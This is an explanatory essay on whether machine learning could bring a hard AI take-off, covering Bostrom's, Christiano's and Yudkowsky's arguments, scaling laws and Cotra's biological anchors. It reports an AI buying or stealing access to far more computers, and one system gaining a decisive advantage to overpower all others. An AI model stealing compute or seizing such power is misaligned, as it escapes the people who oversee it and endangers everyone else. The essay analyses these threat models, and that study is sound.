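# Machine learning as a route to hard take-off

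## What is a hard take-off, and what is machine learning competing with?

A hard take-off, also called a fast take-off or "foom", is a hypothetical rise of artificial intelligence (AI) from roughly human level to far beyond it within days, weeks or a few months. In a slow take-off, also called soft or gradual, the same rise takes years or longer, and weaker systems transform the economy before the strongest ones exist. The idea of a hard take-off goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine clever enough to design cleverer machines. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a hard take-off, argued about it publicly and at length with the economist Robin Hanson, who did not.

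Early accounts of hard take-off mostly featured a program that rewrites its own source code. The AI that people use came from machine learning, which adjusts a model's internal numbers using data or experience instead of having programmers write its abilities by hand. Whether machine learning could produce a hard take-off is a different question from whether a self-rewriting program could.

Speed matters mainly because a slower take-off gives people more time to respond. Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that a soft take-off may leave opportunities to intervene if the first systems have design flaws. The research group Forethought makes a similar point about institutions in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*: laws and norms normally develop through long deliberation and trial and error, and a very quick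 transition leaves no time for either.

### Timing a take-off

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies take-offs by how long a system takes to go from roughly human-level capability to strong superintelligence. He defines strong superintelligence as "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal" (quoted in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*). A take-off is fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. These bands don't always match other definitions. For example, a three-month rise would be hard on the definition above but moderate on Bostrom's.

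Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to measure the speed of take-off by economic growth. By his definition, take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Take-off is fast if the one-year doubling happens without a four-year doubling before it. Output might also never double in a single year, in which case there is no take-off in this sense.

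Doubling in T years takes steady annual growth of 2^(1/T) − 1, which is about 19% for a four-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists past doublings of world output. The one that ended in the year 1000 took a thousand years, the one that ended in 1900 took forty, and the quickest, which ended in 1975, took fifteen, or 4.7% growth a year. Even Christiano's *slow* take-off, with its four-year doubling, therefore has the world economy growing about four times as fast as it did during the quickest doubling on his list.

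Bostrom times changes in the machine and Christiano times changes in the world around it, so their measures can disagree. Sarma defines take-off speed as the rate at which the systems' intelligence changes, regardless of what people notice. He argues that a hard take-off would be less disruptive than a soft one if the systems had the right goals, since they would act with more insight. That is a big assumption, but the distinction between a system's progress and its effects on the world is sound. A system could go from human level to far beyond it inside one laboratory before any effect appeared in national economic statistics.

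The opposite mismatch is also possible. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* discusses a case where AI improves gradually, yet the output figures meet Christiano's test for a fast take-off. Christiano answered with a calculation. Suppose human output is 1, AI labour is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that total output is the sum of the two, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI output grows from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was close to zero and the total was about 1. The take-off is therefore slow, because the economy had already doubled over those four years, even without counting ordinary growth in human output.

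Tripling each year is roughly the dividing line. If AI output grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output, and total output comes nowhere near doubling in the four years before that. Real AI labour is not a perfect substitute for human labour, and *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objects to using output as a proxy at all. The economic test's advantage is that people already collect output data, while nobody has a direct measure of "human level".

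### Speed, jumps and start dates

Arguments about take-off often run together how fast progress is, whether it breaks with its own trend, and when it begins.

A break with the trend is called a discontinuity. AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a discontinuity by how many years early the advance arrived. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a record that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new device now raises it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

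Chess programs show that progress can be fast without a large jump ahead of the trend. In 1984 the best programs were no match for a grandmaster, and by 2018 no human could hope to beat them. AI Impacts found no advance in the top program's rating over that period that was more than ten years ahead of the trend. Another of the project's pages, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, identifies a jump in 2007 of only a little over five years. By contrast, nuclear weapons put the energy released per weight of explosive about seven thousand years ahead of its earlier trend.

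There could also be a discontinuity without a hard take-off. For example, one invention might produce twenty years' worth of AI progress at once, bringing AI to just short of human level, after which progress becomes very slow.

When the rise begins is a separate question from how fast it goes. Someone can expect human-level AI within two years followed by a slow rise, or human-level AI in 2070 followed by a rise that takes a weekend. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, treats the speed of capability gain and the speed of AI's spread through society as separate disputes. It also shows how much a forecast start date depends on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at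 every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

The start date and the speed interact, so the word "slow" can mislead. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares a scenario in which AI speeds up research only once it reaches human level with one in which weaker systems already speed it up somewhat. If the research problem is equally hard in both, the gradual scenario reaches human level *sooner* because AI starts helping earlier. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* adds that smooth progress can also be fast. Simply scaling systems up could make the interval between the first transformatively useful AI and the first generally superhuman one very short, without any sudden jump in progress.

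Much of the worry about hard take-off concerns decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor or system to overpower all others. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and the rise from human level takes two weeks, the company finishes before the rival starts. If the rise takes ten years, a three-month lead matters little unless it grows along the way. AI Impacts holds that such an advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity somewhere. That looks slightly too strong, since AI Impacts concedes on the same page that a fast enough feedback loop could look much like a discontinuity without strictly being one.

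Rapid growth doesn't guarantee a single winner, though. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains that Hanson thinks AI could make the economy double within months, but doubts that any one project would outstrip the rest of the world. He rejects foom because it is local, not because it is fast.

### Bostrom's relation

Bostrom also offers a simple way to think about what sets the pace:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

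Optimisation power is the effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further improvement takes.

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, and one point of improvement on some scale takes 50 researcher-months. The lab gains two points a month. Its AI then becomes good enough to do the work of 300 more researchers, which raises optimisation power to 400. If nothing else changes, the lab now gains eight points a month. But if the easy ideas have run out by then and a point takes 200 researcher-months, the lab still gains only two points a month, with four times the effort. If a new insight had instead reduced the work per point to 25 researcher-months, the lab would gain sixteen points a month.

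In this example the AI supplies 300 of the 400 units of effort, so the lab has passed what Bostrom calls crossover, the point where the system contributes most of what drives its further improvement. After crossover, improving the system adds optimisation power, which improves the system further. This feedback is recursive self-improvement. Most useful technologies are far from crossover. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the hypothetical example of Google making its search 10% faster. If its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvements come 1.0005 times as quickly.

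The relation is true by definition, so the dispute is over how optimisation power and recalcitrance behave. Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise after AI reaches human level, first because success attracts money and talent, and then because the AI contributes to its own improvement. He expects recalcitrance to hold steady or fall. He concludes that a fast or moderate take-off is likely, though he doesn't rule out a slow one.

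*Superintelligence 6* finds the middle step of the argument poorly supported. Projects often attract more effort without coming to drive their own progress, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how much effort would arrive or how far away crossover is. The guide also briefly checks renewable energy, where public research funding rose steeply around 1980, and finds surprisingly little sign of the increase in the technical indicators. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case that nobody has examined closely, but it counts against assuming that more funding speeds up progress.

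Bostrom expects low recalcitrance partly because a newly human-level AI could quickly become much better by reading the whole internet, and partly because its owners could buy it more hardware. In the discussion under the guide, a commenter raises a further objection, asking why anyone would have a human-level AI that had not already used up both. This objection has held up well for large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, which learned by predicting enormous quantities of human text on as much hardware as their makers could pay for. A hard take-off through machine learning would therefore probably have to come from something other than reading the internet for the first time.

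### The two contests

A machine-learning model starts out as a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which determine its output for any input. A training program typically gives the model an example, measures how wrong the output is, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After billions of repetitions, the model can translate text or recognise a tumour, though no programmer wrote down how to do either.

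Some AI systems are specialised, meaning that people build or train them for one task or field, such as chess or the structure of proteins. General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out almost any intellectual task that people can, including unfamiliar ones. The boundary between the two is blurry in practice. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, for instance, require a general system only to do most economically valuable work at or above human level, which tests performance but not learning.

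Machine learning competes with other ways of reaching general intelligence. One is the seed AI, a hypothetical small program, designed by hand, that rewrites itself into a far more capable one. Another is whole brain emulation, which would scan a human brain and run it as software. Bostrom also considers improving human minds through drugs or genetics, and making networks and organisations work better.

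The speed of a take-off depends on which route wins, because the routes differ so much in recalcitrance. Genetic enhancement has to wait for children to grow up. Organisations already absorb a vast amount of effort, yet the world becomes only a couple of percent more productive each year. Emulation might speed up abruptly after the first success, once the remaining work is in software rather than scanning. A seed AI is the classic candidate for a hard take-off, since a small program could in principle test a change to itself in seconds. Training a large model takes weeks or months and a great many chips, which seems likely to slow progress. But machine learning has also produced rapid improvements. Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, wrote in 2017 that Go-playing programs had just improved at an impressive pace with nothing like a seed AI involved.

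The other contest, within machine learning, is between specialised learned systems and a general one, once one exists. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for nanotechnology, expects AI to stay modular, with separate systems that each do their task better than any single general system could. Hanson calls the opposite picture "lumpy" AI, where one agent outcompetes the whole collection of separate systems. A forum post, *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, makes a specific prediction based on the modular view. It says that, given equal data and computing power, a thousand narrow networks will beat one general system at any real business or military objective.

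If Drexler is right, the first general system arrives in a world where specialised ones already do most of the valuable work about as well as it can. Others then already hold most of what it could seize, so take-off is slower. If a general system is much better than all the specialised ones together, its arrival could change a great deal at once.

Specialised systems could also speed up a take-off, however, because AI research is itself a specialised task. AI Impacts notes that AI might begin to contribute to its own development well before the systems involved would be considered generally human-level. A system that could only improve machine-learning models would be narrow, but it might affect the speed of a take-off more than any other.

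## Has machine learning overtaken the other routes to general intelligence?

When the arguments about hard take-off began, machine learning was one of several proposed routes to general intelligence, and neither side of the best-known debate favoured it. It is now the only route that has produced systems with broad abilities. This matters because people's expectations about the speed of take-off came largely from the route they had in mind.

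### The routes before deep learning

Deep learning, which is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers, took over AI research in the years after 2012. Before then, researchers and futurists took at least four other routes seriously.

One other route was the seed AI, whose programmers would have to understand intelligence well enough to write a working core by hand. The core would then look for improvements to its own code, test them, and pass the job on to the improved version. It might need little hardware at first, because its early gains would come from better design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a system that improves quickly by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing access to far more computers, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories. In blog posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson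 and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky expects a rise in capability over weeks or hours.

Before anyone can build a seed AI, someone has to find the theory for it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) gives the example of AIXItl, a design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter for a general intelligence that is optimal in theory. Running it would take an astronomical amount of computation. A useful seed AI would need to be intelligent with far less computation, and nobody has worked out how to write such a program by hand.

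Symbolic AI instead stores knowledge as explicit statements and rules. Someone types in that all birds have wings and that a robin is a bird, and the program concludes that robins have wings. The most ambitious project of this kind is Cyc, which Doug Lenat began in 1984. Lenat argues in *Computers versus Common Sense* that AI has stalled because computers lack the millions of pieces of general knowledge that all people share. His team began entering that knowledge by hand. Other researchers built cognitive architectures, such as Soar and ACT-R, which have fixed components for memory, goals and choosing actions. Researchers then fill these architectures with rules.

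Symbolic AI needs decades of skilled labour, and it suggests a slow take-off because people add knowledge one statement at a time. But Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn for itself by reading and asking questions, which might then speed up progress a great deal.

Whole brain emulation would avoid the need for a theory of intelligence by copying a brain that already works. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sets out a roadmap. Technicians would preserve a brain, scan it in thin slices, work out from the images how its cells connect and behave, and run the result as software. The computing power required depends on how much detail the simulation needs. The paper's estimates range from about 10^18 operations per second, if simple models of neurons are enough, to about 10^25, if the simulation must follow the chemistry inside each cell.

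Supporters of whole brain emulation favoured it partly because they thought its timescale was easier to predict. *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, an undated critique, reports this argument but calls it extreme to expect a working copy of someone's brain before any other kind of intelligent machine. It does not object to the milder idea of studying the brain for clues.

The last of the four routes was simulated evolution. A computer creates a population of programs, scores them on a task, keeps the best, makes small random changes to them, and repeats the process. This needs no theory of intelligence or brain scanner, but it may need an enormous amount of computing power. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought it would work eventually, though perhaps only on a computer the size of the Moon.

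The computation evolution would need to produce intelligence is hard to estimate, because our own existence is a biased sample. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* quotes Bostrom's warning that the evolution of intelligence on Earth doesn't show that it was likely. Even if only one planet in a quintillion ever produced intelligent life, everyone who asked how likely it was would live on such a planet. Evolution is also slow, so a hard take-off by this route could probably start only after the search had produced something that could improve itself by faster means.

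### What Yudkowsky and Hanson expected

Yudkowsky and Hanson followed their 2008 debate with one in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. Much of their disagreement about take-off came from imagining different routes to general intelligence.

Yudkowsky pictured a small team combining a few deep insights of its own with published research to build an AI that can reprogram itself. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe this. In 2011 he guessed that about ten insights were missing, each about as big as the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He argued that the number couldn't be huge because the brain's design has to fit in the human genome. By his figures, the genome is about 750 megabytes, mostly junk, with some 30,000 genes to build the entire body.

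Hanson doubted that insights matter so much. He distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small modular pieces it accumulates. He compared minds to cities. New York is valuable because of the millions of people and businesses in it, and a city with a better street plan in an empty desert would attract few of them. He calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling an AI's effectiveness, would together make it about a million times as effective (2^20), but he thought even this was nowhere near enough for one small project to overtake the world.

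Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team seemed as likely as any small group to race ahead by improving its own tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small improvements from a large community, as well as a few good ideas.

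Hanson understood emulation better than the other routes. He expected dozens of groups to attempt it when a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would fail, since few investors put up with a decade of losses. The first success would attract enormous investment, and the leader would probably be at most about a year ahead. Companies would sell the labour of emulated workers, secrets would leak, and the whole economy would speed up together. Hanson guessed that it would double every week to month.

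Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, wasn't convinced that emulation would keep power spread out, because the first project could scan a few skilled and loyal people, copy them by the million, and have a workforce more united than any company or country has ever had. Hanson replied that firms would choose people to scan for their earning power, and that copies would quarrel, as twins do. Shulman also asked whether a million copies of a brilliant scientist, each thinking a thousand times faster than a person, would really fail to write a superhuman AI by hand within a month. If they could, emulation would still lead to Yudkowsky's scenario. Hanson's case for a gradual take-off therefore required both that emulation come first and that hand-written AI stay very difficult even for emulated researchers. He did expect it to stay that difficult.

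Neither man thought much of neural networks. When someone asked Yudkowsky whether he was using them, he answered "emphatically not". He complained in 2008 that neural networks had failed to produce real AI for thirty years, though he added that this alone didn't prove anything. His deeper objection was to building something without understanding how it works, because its builder couldn't predict what it would do.

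Yudkowsky also listed five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to estimate how many operations the brain performs each second, buy a supercomputer that can match it, and run the best available neural networks. He conceded that two others, copying the brain and simulating evolution, would work eventually, but he did not concede this for the neural-network approach.

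Hanson was just as dismissive, calling it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He defended Cyc and thought other AI projects would want to import its hand-entered knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge, because a program can store the sentence "Paris is the capital of France" without knowing anything about Paris.

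Yudkowsky then asked whether a human baby isn't an example of raw data going into the right architecture. Hanson answered that babies inherit a great deal of information about which patterns to look for, and that parents direct babies' attention and tell them things. He thought an AI would need some way to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows.

Large language models inherit human knowledge by learning to predict text that people wrote. Hanson was right that content would matter enormously, but people didn't have to enter it by hand. Yudkowsky was right that typing in facts was a dead end and that a fairly compact program could acquire knowledge for itself. He was wrong to think its builders would first have to understand intelligence, and the builders turned out to be large, well-funded companies rather than a team in a basement.

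Machine learning's development looks more like Hanson's picture of competition than Yudkowsky's picture of isolation, but it undermined Hanson's specific scenario. Scott Alexander observes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that machine learning advanced much faster than brain uploading, which made Hanson's position less relevant. Christiano became the main defender of gradual take-off, with arguments that don't depend on uploading.

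### Why learning pulled ahead

In 2019 Rich Sutton, a pioneer of teaching machines by trial and error, offered an explanation in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that AI researchers repeatedly try to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but then progress levels off. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so general methods that can use more of it, namely search and learning, eventually win by a wide margin. The lesson is bitter because the researchers' cleverness matters less than they hoped. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

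Computer vision shows how abruptly this could happen within one field. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, with a neural network trained on two gaming graphics cards. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the best rival, which relied on features that researchers had designed.

Sutton's lesson only partly supports machine learning over the other routes. The chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997 won mostly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which it judged by rules people had written. Sutton has also since doubted that language models are the right path, partly because they depend so heavily on human text. His argument counts most clearly against symbolic AI. Doubling Cyc's computing power doesn't double the number of facts it has, because people still have to enter them.

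With neural networks, researchers could even measure what extra computation would buy. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), trained many models of different sizes and found that their errors followed a power law. In its simplest form:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, and C₀ is a constant. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The law applies when developers divide each increase in compute suitably between a larger model and more data.

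Suppose a model has a loss of 3.00. It is roughly as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Doubling the compute multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.966, which lowers it to 2.90, equivalent to choosing among about 18 words. That gain is small, but ten doublings, or about a thousand times the compute, lower the loss to 2.12, equivalent to choosing among about 8 words.

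A power law with such a small exponent meant that each further gain cost more than the last, but it had the great advantage of being predictable. A company could train small models cheaply and extrapolate from their results to estimate what a much larger model would achieve before paying for it. Seed AI research never had a similar way to predict progress. A team that was three insights short of a seed AI had no way to know this, and spending ten times as much money might not have brought it any closer.

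Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the simple law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Their formula also includes a minimum loss that no amount of compute can get below, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Lower loss isn't the same as greater ability, and the laws forecast only how well a model predicts text, not when it will be able to do a particular job.

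A 2014 essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk anticipated part of this, reporting a common view among data scientists that data matters more than the choice of learning algorithm. The essay applied this view to take-off, arguing that if gains come mostly from data, they are limited by hardware, which usually improves steadily. The argument has since become stronger in one way, because training does take vast amounts of hardware. But companies have increased their spending much faster than chips have improved, so the computation used for the largest models has grown far more quickly than the hardware trend alone would suggest.

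They could do so because nearly every improvement was worth money. A mediocre language model can draft an email, but half an emulated brain is useless, and so is a seed AI that can't yet improve itself. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, when the model still made frequent and obvious mistakes. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and customers paid to use it too. Hanson's emulation projects would have needed investors willing to wait years for a product. Even the chips used in early machine learning were cheap, because video-game players had paid for their development.

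### How much computation did biology need?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate how much training compute a transformative AI might need. Her report, *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, is now mainly of historical interest, but it gives a useful scale for comparing machine learning with the brain and with evolution.

Cotra's lowest anchor is a human lifetime of learning. She assumes the brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 operations per second. A person reaches age 32 after about 10^9 seconds, so growing up takes about 10^24 operations. The highest anchor is evolution. She estimates that all the nervous systems of our ancestors and their contemporaries performed about 10^25 operations per second for about 10^16 seconds, which gives a total of about 10^41 operations. Her other anchors lie between these two. Combining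 all the anchors, she put the median date for transformative AI at around 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to around 2040.

| | Training compute (operations) | Compared with a human lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | about a third |
| Human lifetime anchor | 10^24 | 1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 20 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 times |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 10^17 times |

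The research institute Epoch AI estimated the figures for GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4, since the developers didn't publish them. Epoch also found that the compute used to train the largest models grew four- or fivefold each year. Another year at that rate would bring the largest run in 2026 to about 2 × 10^27 operations, or 2,000 lifetimes. This extrapolation doesn't describe any particular model.

Machine learning passed the lifetime anchor years ago, but human-level AI didn't arrive then. The brain may do more computation than Cotra assumed, or today's learning algorithms may use computation less efficiently than the brain does. A lifetime estimate also leaves out whatever evolution built into a baby. Cotra had allowed for all this and gave the lifetime anchor little weight, so she never strongly predicted that passing it would bring human-level AI.

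Training Grok 4 took about one 200-trillionth of the computation in Cotra's estimate for evolution. Even if training compute kept growing 4.5-fold every year, closing that gap would take more than twenty years, and electricity and chips would probably run short long before then. Learning from human text has already produced broadly capable systems with a tiny fraction of that computation, so simulating evolution now looks hopeless by comparison, unless someone finds a shortcut that avoids most of the computation Cotra counted.

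Using the lifetime anchor is somewhat ironic, because it begins with the same step as the plan that Yudkowsky ridiculed in 2008, which was to count the brain's operations and buy a computer to match. Yudkowsky criticised Cotra's method too, arguing that an AI needn't use computation in anything like the way a brain does. That is a good reason to distrust the dates she derived from it, but spending roughly brain-sized amounts of computation on neural networks still worked much better than he had expected.

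### Where the other routes stand

Brain emulation has advanced, but it started far from its goal. In 1986 biologists published a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published one for an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly.

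Researchers have mapped only small pieces of mammal brains in this kind of detail. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with roughly half a billion connections. A whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger, and a human brain is more than a million times larger.

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but it isn't an emulation, because it doesn't fully show how strongly the neurons affect each other or how their connections change as the animal learns. Even without this information, Philip Shiu and colleagues made a useful simulation in 2024. They gave every neuron in the fly's wiring diagram the same simple behaviour, and the simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. In November 2025 the Allen Institute and its Japanese partners announced a simulation of an entire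 mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, on the Fugaku supercomputer. They built it from general data about mouse brain cells, so it isn't a copy of any particular mouse's cortex, and it doesn't do what a mouse can do.

FlyWire and MICrONS both used machine learning to trace neurons through millions of images, and people corrected the mistakes. If brain emulation eventually succeeds, it will probably be because machine learning made it affordable.

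Symbolic AI survives in a similar way, as part of larger systems. By the time Lenat died in 2023, Cyc had accumulated tens of millions of rules and facts over almost forty years, but it still couldn't educate itself by reading. Hybrids of symbolic systems and neural networks have done much better. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, argued for them in 1991 in *Logical vs. Analogical*, because he thought neural networks alone were bad at reasoning and logical systems alone were bad at representing approximate connections between things.

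Google DeepMind's AlphaProof seemed to vindicate this view. In 2024 it used a neural network to search for proofs and a symbolic program to check every step. Together with a geometry system, also a hybrid, it scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of the company's Gemini language model scored 35 points, enough for gold, working in ordinary English within the contest's time limit of four and a half hours.

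This repeats Sutton's pattern of a more general method overtaking a more specialised one, and in this case it took only a year. Symbolic methods are still useful for checking a learned model's work, because a proof checker can guarantee that a proof is correct and no language model can.

Evolutionary search also has specialized uses. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions go on to the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. The language models make the search practical because many of their proposed changes are sensible, whereas random mutation would almost certainly have needed far more attempts.

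### What it means to be ahead

Whether machine learning has overtaken the other routes depends on the measure, and one measure is ability. Hand-written software is often still better at a single, precisely defined task, such as adding up a column of figures. But learned systems have no serious rival across the broad range of tasks that general intelligence involves, since no brain emulation can hold a conversation and no seed AI exists.

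The comparison on cost is a bit less one-sided. Training a leading model takes hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas a seed AI might in theory run on a single computer, though nobody has built one. Once a company has trained a model, it can copy it for almost nothing and spread the training cost over millions of customers. Even a perfect emulation might struggle to compete on price. Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest estimate is that it would need 10^18 operations per second, a thousand times what Cotra thought enough to match what the brain *does*. An emulation has to reproduce the brain's machinery, including parts that contribute little, while a learned model only has to produce useful results.

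Machine learning systems still learn less from each example than the brain does. A child learns to speak from millions of words, while large language models train on trillions. This is one reason some researchers expect brain-like AGI, a hypothetical AI whose learning algorithms resemble the brain's, to overtake today's models.

Speed of improvement matters most for take-off. Machine learning has the best record so far, having improved year after year while Cyc stalled and brain emulation moved from worms to flies. But a working seed AI could improve faster, because it wouldn't have to wait for long training runs. Seed AI was the route that made hard take-off seem most plausible in 2008, so machine learning's lead over it is a reason to think a hard take-off less likely than Yudkowsky did then.

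That reason is weaker than it seems, because progress on one route can help another. Shulman's question about emulated scientists applies equally to scientists produced by machine learning. If machine learning produces AI researchers as good as the best people, but far more numerous and much faster, they could resume work on the seed AI that human programmers never managed to write.

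## Why might progress through machine learning be gradual?

Take-off could be slow even if machine learning keeps advancing. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano argued that a slow take-off is more likely than a fast one. His argument would apply to most technologies, but it fits machine learning much better than it fits a seed AI. Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on the essay in September 2021, and he and Christiano then argued about it online for several hours (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021).

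### Christiano's argument

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than a better one. If many people are working on the problem, somebody will probably finish the worse version first. So before anyone has an extremely capable general system, someone should have one that is a little less capable.

He then claims that the weaker system would have almost as large an effect on the world. The economy would grow almost as fast with it, and its owner would gain almost as much military power. If both claims are true, the effects of AI build up over a series of systems instead of arriving with one.

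Suppose a breakthrough in AI research takes 1,000 hours of human work. As AI improves, the human share falls to 100 hours, then ten, then one, and eventually none. Most of the speedup comes from systems that still need people. Removing the last hour of human work saves little time, because by then the AI's share of the work takes much longer than an hour.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander considers the objection to gradual progress that no AI could do two-thirds of groundbreaking research without being able to do all of it. He doubts this, because there are probably laboratories where interns do a lot of the work but still need a brilliant professor to solve some of the problems.

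Christiano applies the same reasoning to foom. If a system could go foom in a day, he says, then a system that existed years earlier could have done so in a month, and would have taken off first. A month is still a hard take-off, but by the same argument, a system that needs a year should come before the one that needs a month. The first system able to start a take-off should therefore start a slow one, unless weaker systems can't start one at all.

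Christiano doesn't regard any of this as proof. According to Alexander, he still gives a fast take-off about one chance in three.

### What machine learning adds

Machine learning is strong evidence that worse versions of an AI system come before better ones. A slightly worse language model can be the same program with fewer parameters or less training, so developers can build it without a separate invention. They also usually train smaller models first. By contrast, a seed AI might have no useful smaller version.

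Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Codex, a model for writing code that OpenAI had released a few weeks earlier. Yudkowsky thought it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was still nearly useless and would improve fairly smoothly with each doubling in size or year of research. He thought the risk of a jump depended on whether people build the first version of something before or after it would be extremely important. He expected them to build it somewhat before, as they had with Codex.

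The argument also depends on competition. If only one group is working on a problem, it might skip the worse version or keep it secret. Christiano attributes the success of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo to a lack of competition. Individual programmers had set the standard in computer Go until a large, well-funded laboratory took up the problem, so there were easy gains left to make. He estimates that the resulting jump was equivalent to a few years of progress. In a later conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano still thought that Yudkowsky was overestimating AlphaGo's lead.

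Such gains should be harder to find once many companies are spending heavily. In 2021 Christiano guessed that the world spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and expected this to reach trillions before AI transformed everything. Much of that growth has since happened. In 2025 the largest American technology companies spent several hundred billion dollars on capital projects, a large part of it on data centres for AI.

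However, fast growth in spending can cause a jump. Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if investment went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. A company that suddenly spends ten times the previous record can skip several of the intermediate models his argument relies on.

Yudkowsky objects that competitors seldom pursue every promising idea. Many people were trying to improve transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, and governments were spending enormous sums on weapons when physicists built the first nuclear reactor. In both cases the total spending was large, but little of it went to the idea that worked. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's word "secrets" for valuable ideas that people could discover but few yet know. If the route to general intelligence depends on a secret, one group could spend a billion dollars on it before anyone else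 has spent a hundred million.

This objection challenges a premise of the argument, but its strength depends on how general intelligence arrives. Researchers have published the basic method for scaling up large language models, and companies all over the world are copying it. A new learning algorithm, however, could still be kept secret.

### One training run and the next model

Christiano judges the speed of take-off by how much better a finished model is than the best one that somebody could have trained six months earlier. He considers the improvement within a single training run almost irrelevant, although it looks something like a hard take-off. A model starts with random parameters and produces gibberish. It can go from terrible to excellent in days, though the largest models take longer.

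His reason is financial. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train a system capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train a system that would "merely radically transform the world", and then made enormous profits for six months. It would be strange if nobody had done so.

The compute figures are consistent with a small gap between successive models. If the compute used for the largest models grows about 4.5-fold each year, it slightly more than doubles every six months. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a model trained with half the compute has a loss only about 3.5% higher. Better algorithms and data widen the gap, but it is still tiny compared with the gap between a single model on the first and last days of its training run.

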